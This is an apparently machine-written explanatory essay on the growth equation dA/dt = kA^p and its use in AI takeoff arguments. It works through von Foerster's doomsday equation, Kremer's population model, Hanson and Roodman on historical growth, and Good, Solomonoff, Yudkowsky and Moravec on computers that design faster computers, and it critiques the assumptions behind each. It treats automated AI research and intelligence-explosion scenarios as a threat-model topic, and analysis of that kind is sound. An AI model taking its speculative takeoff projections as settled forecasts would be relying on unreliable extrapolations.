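# The use and abuse of simple growth equations in AI takeoff arguments

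## What a growth equation says and what its exponent decides

A growth equation is a short formula in which the speed of a process depends on how far the process has already gone. Epidemiologists use such equations to model the spread of outbreaks, and economists use them to model technological progress. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), they appear mostly in arguments over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People use them there to work out whether progress would speed up without limit, settle into a steady pace, or fade if AI did the research that improves AI.

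AI R&D is now partly automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI's share of approved code at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%. METR, an outside evaluator, tried to estimate how much faster this makes the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relay METR's main estimates that progress is at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because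 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even solid evidence that the pace of progress had doubled would leave the question of takeoff open. If the pace doubles once and stays there, each year brings two years' worth of progress, but there is no explosion. Takeoff arguments depend on whether the extra progress raises the pace again, and by how much. This is feedback, in which the output of a process becomes an input to it. Feedback is common. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for example, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that arguably most technologies have some loop of this kind. They also reject the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 inference from machines that can design better machines to an unquestionable "intelligence explosion". If improvements get harder to find fast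 enough, progress can slow even when the loop is fully operating, so a takeoff argument needs a numerical estimate of the loop's strength.

### One equation and its exponent

Let A stand for the level of AI technology. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, algorithmic progress cut the requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose by a factor of 700. Write dA/dt for the rate of change of A, meaning how much A is gaining per year at a given moment. The equation behind most of the takeoff literature is then

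dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the pace responds to the level already reached. Each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^p, which is 1.41 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 1, and 2.83 at p = 1.5.

Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope of the curve. For most relationships the slope varies along the curve, but for a power law it is the same everywhere and equals the exponent. Here the input is A and the output is the pace of improvement, so at p = 1.5 a system that is 1% better improves about 1.5% faster.

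Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows why p = 1 is the threshold. The left side becomes the growth rate, which is the gain as a fraction of the current level, and the right side becomes kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out". When p equals 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, which they describe as self-sustaining acceleration.

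The term "fizzling out" is slightly misleading. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows without limit, and its yearly gain keeps increasing in absolute terms while shrinking as a percentage of A. In this equation, p below 1 does not mean that AI progress will come to a halt.

Notation varies between papers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, develops the same equation with r in place of the p used above. Chan and colleagues also use an r with a threshold at 1, but theirs is the "returns to research effort", a ratio from an economic model of innovation rather than an exponent on A, so a value of r from one paper can't be used in the other's formula.

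### Solving it

To get from the pace to the level, collect everything with A in it on one side and add up the small changes from the start, where A = A₀. For any p other than 1 the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is the familiar exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(kt).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily with time and the power outside it is positive, so A grows like a power of t. Growth is linear at p = 0 and quadratic at p = 0.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has a table that goes up to p = 0.999, where A grows like t to the thousandth power. Any exponential eventually overtakes even that, though it can take a very long time.

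With p above 1 the sign of (1−p) flips. Now the bracket shrinks as time passes, and the power outside it is negative, so A shoots up as the bracket nears zero. It reaches zero at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This date is a finite-time singularity. A passes every finite level before t*, and its graph climbs towards a vertical line at t* that it never crosses.

When p is above 1, growth is called hyperbolic, and it reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Going from A to 2A takes A^(1−p)(1 − 2^(1−p)) / (k(p−1)) years. Doubling the starting level changes only the first factor, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 2 that ratio is one half, so if the first doubling takes a year, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds 2. The same ratio applies when p is below 1, but it is then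 greater than 1. At p = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

For example, if A₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, all three curves start at the same level and grow at the same initial rate.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
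| 1.9 years | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At p = 1.5 the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 years, and the full infinite series of doublings takes exactly two years. Most of the growth comes in the last few weeks.

The singularity date is very sensitive to p. With these starting values, t* is 1/(p−1) years, so the singularity comes at two years for p = 1.5, ten years for p = 1.1 and a hundred years for p = 1.01. With p = 1.01, A is 7.54 after two years, compared with 7.39 for the plain exponential. The model still has a singularity, but it makes little difference for a decade or more.

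### Early data separate the cases poorly

After three months, the highest and lowest curves in the table are about 3% apart, and few measures of AI ability are precise enough to detect that difference. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows k in advance and whoever fits the curve chooses it. Over the first six months, an exponential with k = 0.89 stays within 1.3% of the p = 0.5 curve, and one with k = 1.15 stays within about 2% of the p = 1.5 curve. At two years, the first exponential gives 6 when the p = 0.5 curve is at 4, and the second gives 10 when the p = 1.5 curve is infinite.

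Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated 500 outbreaks with the equation above, setting p at 0.96, just under the exponential case, and k at 0.4 per day. They fitted an exponential to the first three generations of infection, fifteen days in all, and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts drifted away from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations. With k at 0.4, lowering p from 1 to 0.96 reduces the number of cases by day thirty from over 160,000 to about 18,000. Estimates of p for real outbreaks vary far more than this, and ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 across districts of West Africa hit by Ebola.

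Measurements of AI progress can also fit both an exponential and a curve that levels off. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. An exponential that doubles every seven months fitted the horizons of 15 leading models with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the same 15 points with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Their best fit put the turning point in June 2025, which had already passed, and this would have meant that a plateau was coming. But they wrote that data alone could not rule out either curve, which was correct in February 2026.

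Newer models have since provided evidence against the sigmoid. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement that late is hard to reconcile with growth that began to level off in mid-2025.

A shortening doubling time does not prove that p is above 1. The equation keeps k constant, and k stands for everything that comes from outside the loop, such as computing power and human researchers. If companies keep adding those, doublings can get shorter at any value of p. Cunningham and colleagues account for this in their definition, which counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if it happens without growth in the outside inputs.

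### What a toy model can and cannot do

An equation with one variable and two constants is a toy model, a deliberately simplified model meant to show what follows from stated assumptions. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2013) warns against taking such models too literally but says they are useful because they "force us to show our assumptions". He thinks their predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes when an assumption changes. The table above shows this for p. Two people who argue over whether AI will "take off" may disagree only about p, and once they see that, they can look for evidence about it.

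The usual objection to p above 1 is that nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must be wrong. Sandberg discusses a careful version of this objection by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen. They required any plausible history of knowledge to meet two conditions: it must never become infinite at a finite future date, and it must not start from zero at a finite past date. Only exponential growth meets both, because the first condition rules out p above 1 and the second rules out p below 1. Curves with p below 1 reach zero when run backwards; in the worked example, the p = 0.5 curve does so two years before the start.

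Sandberg answers that no one should expect such an abstract model to hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where the theories stop applying. He thinks a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on whether it breaks down at some future date. Ord defends such models in much the same way and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity.

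This seems right, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose p is 1.5 until A reaches 100, which takes 1.8 years, and 0.5 from then on, with k adjusted so that the pace doesn't jump. After two years A is 400 rather than infinite, and its growth rate is falling. Even so, 400 is more than fifty times what the exponential gives, so anyone who dismissed the model because of its singularity would have missed nearly all of this growth. But if the model holds only over a limited range, someone has to say where that range ends, and the equation doesn't help with that.

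Nothing in the equation determines the exponent p. The algebra works for any value, so a writer can pick 1.5 to get an explosion or 0.9 to avoid one. Choosing p = 1.5 already implies a singularity, so a derivation that starts there only restates its assumption. Sandberg noted that published economic models usually seemed to avoid "unrealistic" explosive growth by choosing equations that preclude it, while people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting models that have one.

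The assumption that p stays constant is the hardest to notice. p combines the effects of many processes, and Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against acceleration: diminishing returns, the need for computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. There is no reason for all of these to keep the same strength while A grows a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that they won't, and point out that self-sustaining acceleration at one moment doesn't imply it will last. A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but only over the range of A in which it was measured.

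## Fitting curves to human history, from the 1960 doomsday equation onward

The longest record anyone has used to estimate p is the size of the human population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a growth equation to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve became infinite in late 2026. The date passed last month, when a little over 8 billion people were alive.

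The equation described the past well but failed as a forecast. Economists later worked out an explanation for both, and people now use it to argue that AI could set off this kind of growth again.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals in a limited space compete for food. Von Foerster's team suggested that people might be different. People communicate and can join forces, so a larger population might cope better with hazards and grow faster as a result. The team therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N, which gives dN/dt = kN^p with p above 1. They estimated the constants from 24 published figures, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and got

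N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity. The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7%.

The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026, about 25 times the real number. If the singularity is moved to 2032, the late end of the margin, the formula gives 29 billion, which is still far too high.

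For several decades the formula did much better. The actual figures up to 1990 in this table come from economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2026 | 205 | just over 8 |

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the equation's schedule in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and its doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

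The growth rate had fallen below the formula's well before that. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula predicted 2.4%, but the population grew by only 1.8%. When Umpleby's note appeared, the population was still larger than predicted only because of a lead built up earlier. Checking only the level of an accelerating curve can therefore miss a break for a decade or more.

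The trend broke because birth rates fell. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as David Roodman noted in a post for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. He says the forecast was tongue-in-cheek, and was meant to show how hopeless it is to model a changing system with fixed constants and to urge people to act on population growth.

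### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster's team had a hunch about cooperation and a good fit, but no account of why p should be close to 2. Kremer derived that value from assumptions about food and ideas. (He uses the letter p for population; here it is N, and p remains the growth exponent.)

He starts with production. Output Y depends on technology A, on population and on land. The amount of land is fixed, so he sets it to 1 and writes

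Y = A·N^α

with α below 1. Each additional person working the same land adds less than the one before, so output per person, A·N^(α−1), falls as the population grows.

Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that living standards stay at subsistence. If output per person rises above some level ȳ, the population grows until output per person is back at ȳ. Setting A·N^(α−1) equal to ȳ gives the population that a given technology can support:

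N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1−α is land's share of output, and the population N grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology A. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of land's share. With that value, N rises with the cube of A, so 1% better technology supports about 3% more people.

His assumption about ideas is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people means twice as many useful inventions. Technology therefore grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows at 1/(1−α) times that rate, and multiplying by N turns the growth rate into the number of people added per year:

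dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]·N²

This is the familiar equation with p = 2, very close to the 2.01 that von Foerster's team had found by fitting. That value applies only to population. The same model written in terms of A has p = 4 when land's share is a third, because N rises with the cube of A.

Kremer also tried a more general rule for ideas, which he took from the economist Charles Jones. In that rule λ measures how much research output rises with the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent for population becomes

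p = 1 + λ − β(1−α)

so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ/β, the returns to research r, is greater than land's share of output. That is a low bar. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which means λ = 1 and β = 1. With land's share at a third, p is still 1.67. As long as better technology keeps producing more people, ideas can get a good deal harder to find without stopping the acceleration.

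### Kremer's tests

Kremer put together population figures from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 humans, to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of that period. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share dropped to 62% when he gave long periods more weight, since averages over them are less noisy, but the slope hardly changed. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4.

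This is good evidence that growth accelerated, but weaker evidence of why. Population and its growth rate both rose sharply in the last two centuries, but so did many other things. Kremer argues that few other variables accelerated enough to fit the data as well, and that the calendar year has almost no predictive power. But he also reports that an exponential function of the year can displace population in the regression if he chooses its constant suitably.

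His other test avoids this problem by comparing places instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people find more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500, their ranking in technology matched their ranking in size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, since its people had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

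There are only five regions, however, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also matches the regions' ranking better than their densities. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate he uses. The test makes it hard to believe that population had no effect on technology, but five regions are too few to determine an exponent precisely.

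Kremer's model also shows where the growth equation stops applying. Populations can only grow so fast, and once technology improves faster than people can multiply, output per person rises above subsistence. Rising income at first leads to more surviving children, but once incomes are high, parents have fewer. Population growth then peaks and falls while incomes keep rising, much as happened after 1968.

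### One curve or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson interpreted much the same history differently. Using estimates of total world output over two million years, he suggested that growth had been exponential most of the time, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. His preferred model has three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode, which the world is still gradually moving towards, has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The model's average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

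Part of that advantage comes from flexibility, since Hanson's version has eight adjustable numbers and the curve that von Foerster's team fitted had three. A fairer check is to fit the models only to figures up to 1900 and compare their predictions with what happened next. A simple sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version that Hanson prefers predicted only 22-fold.

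Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and Hanson asked what another jump of that size would look like. In the three-mode version, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and he thought the change could come within a century. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the choice of model. A sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, and the same reasoning then gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Both versions rely on very few past jumps, and Hanson adds one by counting the jump from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

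Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to a single curve but added randomness. His data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Fitting a smooth curve treats events such as the Black Death as temporary errors, after which history returns to the curve. Roodman's model instead applies random shocks to the growth process itself, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He could then simulate history thousands of times from the same starting point and see where the actual path fell among the simulated ones.

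For most of the record, actual output fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model the chance of no explosion is negligible. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he extends the matching smooth curve to $500 trillion of output ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a p of about 1.56.

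Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and checking its prediction for the next one. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, while the four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low relative to its predictions. He concluded that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. The recent gap resembles the one in the population data of the 1980s. In 2019 the smooth curve gave output of roughly $80 trillion, not far above the actual $74 trillion, but it was rising by more than 6% a year, while actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%.

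*Does economic history point toward a singularity* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) raised the more basic problem that nobody knows the ancient numbers well enough to tell these models apart. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the early population figures, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output data don't provide a separate check, because for most of history they are population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's series, for example, begins with 4 million people at $400 each.

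An error by a factor of 1.5 in a single population figure can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. This implies that the population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If there were 255 million people in the year 1, the doubling times are about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slowed down. Errors of that size are quite plausible, since the other data sets in Kremer's appendix put the population at that time anywhere from 133 million to 300 million. Kremer reran his regression on three of these data sets and still found that growth rose with population, but all three include the modern surge, which would remain even if the ancient figures were corrected.

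Garfinkel also doubts that one process lies behind the whole curve. Biological evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, whereas farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading crops, and industrial societies by using fossil fuels. If so, a few unrelated accelerations may just look like a smooth hyperbola on a graph that covers ten thousand years. Roodman replied that anyone can make any curve fit by calling every departure from it an error, so a proper test needs a model of how the errors arise. But he conceded that with data this bad it was "not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

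That concession seems right. The data clearly show that growth rose from less than 0.1% a year before 1600 to 2% in the 1960s, but not whether it sped up steadily or in a few jumps. The difference matters for forecasts. If growth follows a single curve, it keeps speeding up as the economy gets larger, until something interrupts that feedback. If it sped up in jumps, the size of the economy isn't enough to predict when the next jump will come, or whether there will be one.

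### Would AI restart the loop?

In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, and the acceleration ended when people grew richer and chose to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, output could buy more workers directly, and family size would no longer limit their number. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* cautiously suggests that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but that such biological limits might change once machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Sandberg concluded from his survey of growth models that extremely rapid growth would become likely if mental capital could be copied, as it could with AI.

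The same algebra applies to artificial workers. In Kremer's model, subsistence means that every ȳ of output supports one more person. If the economy instead spends a share s of its output on artificial workers that each cost c a year to run, their number is sY/c, which is the same relationship with c/s in place of ȳ. If they can replace people everywhere and nothing else in the model changes, their number grows at a rate proportional to its square, so p is again 2.

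The failure of the doomsday equation's forecast for 13 November 2026 is poor evidence against an AI takeoff. The forecast failed because people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, and a company has no similar reason to want fewer AI systems as it gets richer.

Whether p would be above 1 in the new loop is a separate question. In Kremer's general version, p is above 1 only if r exceeds the share of output that goes to inputs nobody can expand. For early farmers, that input was land, which received about a third of output. If AI can do every job, the share might be smaller, because the economy can build more factories and power stations. But if some work still needs people, their number is fixed much as the supply of land is. If people and land together received 80% of output, r would have to be above 0.8. The argument from history assumes that machines can replace people throughout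 the economy, and the population record provides no evidence about that.

The historical record also provides little evidence about r for AI research. Kremer combined the long-run data with modern growth rates and arrived at λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which makes r equal to 2. This estimate is for human technology in general, and it assumes that research effort grows in proportion to population. If the share of people doing research has risen, as it has in modern economies, the same progress took more effort and r is lower. And if Hanson and Garfinkel are right that growth came in jumps, there may be no single value of r to apply to AI research.

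The old dates don't carry over either, because von Foerster's 2026 and Roodman's 2047 both come from extending a curve as though the loop had never broken. A loop that runs on artificial workers would start from today's economy with its own value of k, which depends on what those workers cost and how much research they do.

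## Computers that design faster computers, 1965 to 1999

In the population models, growth could speed up only as fast as people had children. From the 1960s, people working on computers described a shorter loop, in which research produces machines that then do the research. The best-known early version has no equation. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

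By Good's definition, the first machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it can probably improve on their work. But an explosion also requires improvements to keep coming at least as fast, so each one has to make the next at least as easy. Good didn't state this premise, and it doesn't follow from his definition. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever 22% better than the first. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, his definition implies only that dA/dt is above zero. For each doubling of A to take no longer than the one before, p has to be at least 1.

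CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, used computer chess to question the premise. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. If intelligence is like a chess rating, exponential improvement in the inputs yields only steady gains. But a chess rating is roughly a logarithm of the odds of winning. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% at any level of play, so every 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, and a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chess can therefore support or weaken Good's argument, depending on the scale used to measure intelligence.

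### Solomonoff's two equations

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by counting researchers and dollars. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let C be the size of the computer science community, with people and machines added together and the human community counted as 1. He also needed the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, which he called x and which is A in the notation used so far. Both equal 1 at the start, when machines with human-level ability become cheap enough to matter. His equations are

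dC/dt = R·A

dA/dt = a·C·A

where R is yearly spending on AI computers and a is a constant. The first equation turns money into researchers. The second makes the growth rate of A proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose a so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was roughly the rate he saw in the 1980s. Once the machines match the humans, C is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

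Spending stays constant in this model, the machines bought each year keep working, and the human staff never grows. All of the acceleration therefore comes from cheaper computing. Combining the equations gives

dC/dt = R + a(C² − 1)/2

When C is large the square dominates, so the community grows with p = 2. The matching exponent for A is 1.5.

C becomes infinite for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for R = 1, a budget that would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, 11.11 years for a tenth of that budget, and 21.51 years for a hundredth. Money makes little difference because human researchers keep cutting costs in the meantime. If costs halve every four years, computing gets ten times cheaper in about 13 years, so a laboratory with a very small budget can mostly make up for it by waiting.

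He also gave dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the whole community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years later they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity after about 11 more years, around 2036. These dates are based only on hardware prices. He thought the general theory of problem solving the machines would need could take from 1 to 50 years.

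Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But even that growth requires the equations to hold almost up to the point where they give infinity. In his model, C reaches 100 just six weeks before the singularity, when the cost of computing has halved thirteen times and is about 8,700 times lower than at the start. If the cost kept halving every four years instead, the same budget would make the community a little over four times its original size.

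He knew that the weakest part of his argument was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so only because engineers had introduced radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. The technologies in sight in 1985 seemed able to cut costs by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

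In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas better than people can. In the economists' notation, this means λ is above 1. He had no data on the question, and his equations use λ = 1. Economists usually put λ at 1 or below, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

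### Two years, one year, six months

A simpler version of the argument is now better known. Ord credits it to Solomonoff, although the 1985 paper uses four-year halvings and has no such series. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

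2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, used this argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that computing power would go to infinity four years after computers doing research reached human equivalence.

Here the growth rate of speed is proportional to speed itself, so p is 2. This is higher than the 1.5 in Solomonoff's model because every researcher gets the new chips at once, for free, whereas Solomonoff's laboratories have to buy more machines and keep the old ones. The four-year figure also depends on the researchers upgrading only when a doubling is complete. If they use each improvement as soon as they find it, the singularity comes after 2.9 years.

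The series requires everything, including chip manufacturing, to speed up along with the researchers' thinking, so that the twenty-first doubling takes one minute. Ord points out that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips, especially one that needs a new method.

In the same 1996 exchange, Hanson had also objected that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer to improve themselves. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive Moore's law would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty increased. One can see that this is wrong by letting each doubling take more work than the last.

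| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of doublings (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential |
| 3 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |

If the work doubles each time, the increase exactly cancels the researchers' gain in speed, and computers that design computers only keep Moore's law going at its old rate.

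Two years later, in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) looked for historical evidence. If the doubling time depends on how much computer research gets done, more human researchers should have shortened it too. Hanson believed that the doubling time hadn't changed in proportion to the number of hardware researchers over the previous half century, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He also doubted that doubling their number next year would double the pace. Counting researchers is a useful but imperfect way to check the argument against history, since two people may duplicate work that one person working at double speed would not.

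Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He said no one could justify continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. But he called it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to deal with those before anyone should accept it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because a model gives a lower bound only if the things it leaves out would, on balance, make growth faster. Rising difficulty would make it slower, and nobody knew by how much.

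### Moravec's link between knowledge and speed

In February 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote a short note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that separated what researchers know from how fast their computers run. The title refers to the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had argued in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would bring much faster progress but, as Sandberg notes, had given no quantitative model.

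Moravec used W for "world knowledge" and V for the memory and speed of computers, and chose units that made the constants disappear. His first assumption was

V = exp(W)

so each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He was thinking of independent innovations. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, those three make a computer eight times as effective.

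The outcome then depends on who adds to W. If a constant number of humans work unassisted at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. This gives W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V and the solution is

V = −1/t

Time t starts negative and rises to zero, where V becomes infinite. V is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −½ and 4 at t = −¼, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In terms of speed alone, the equation is dV/dt = V², which has p = 2, as the halving series does.

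Moravec thought it most realistic that humans would keep working while computers gradually overtook them. This assumption gives dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). While V is small, humans do nearly all the research and computer speed follows Moore's law. As computers take over, p rises from 1 towards 2.

In this version, the singularity comes with very little warning. Computers contribute as much as humans when V = 1, and the singularity comes exactly one old doubling time later, which is two years if speed used to double every two years. Eight years before the singularity, V is 1/15, compared with 1/16 under Moore's law alone. Four years before, it is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

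Moravec then decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation. He tried weaker links, but V = exp(√W) still produced a singularity, and so did the version with the fourth root of W. The singularity disappeared only when he weakened the link to V = W, which gives dW/dt = W and so exponential growth.

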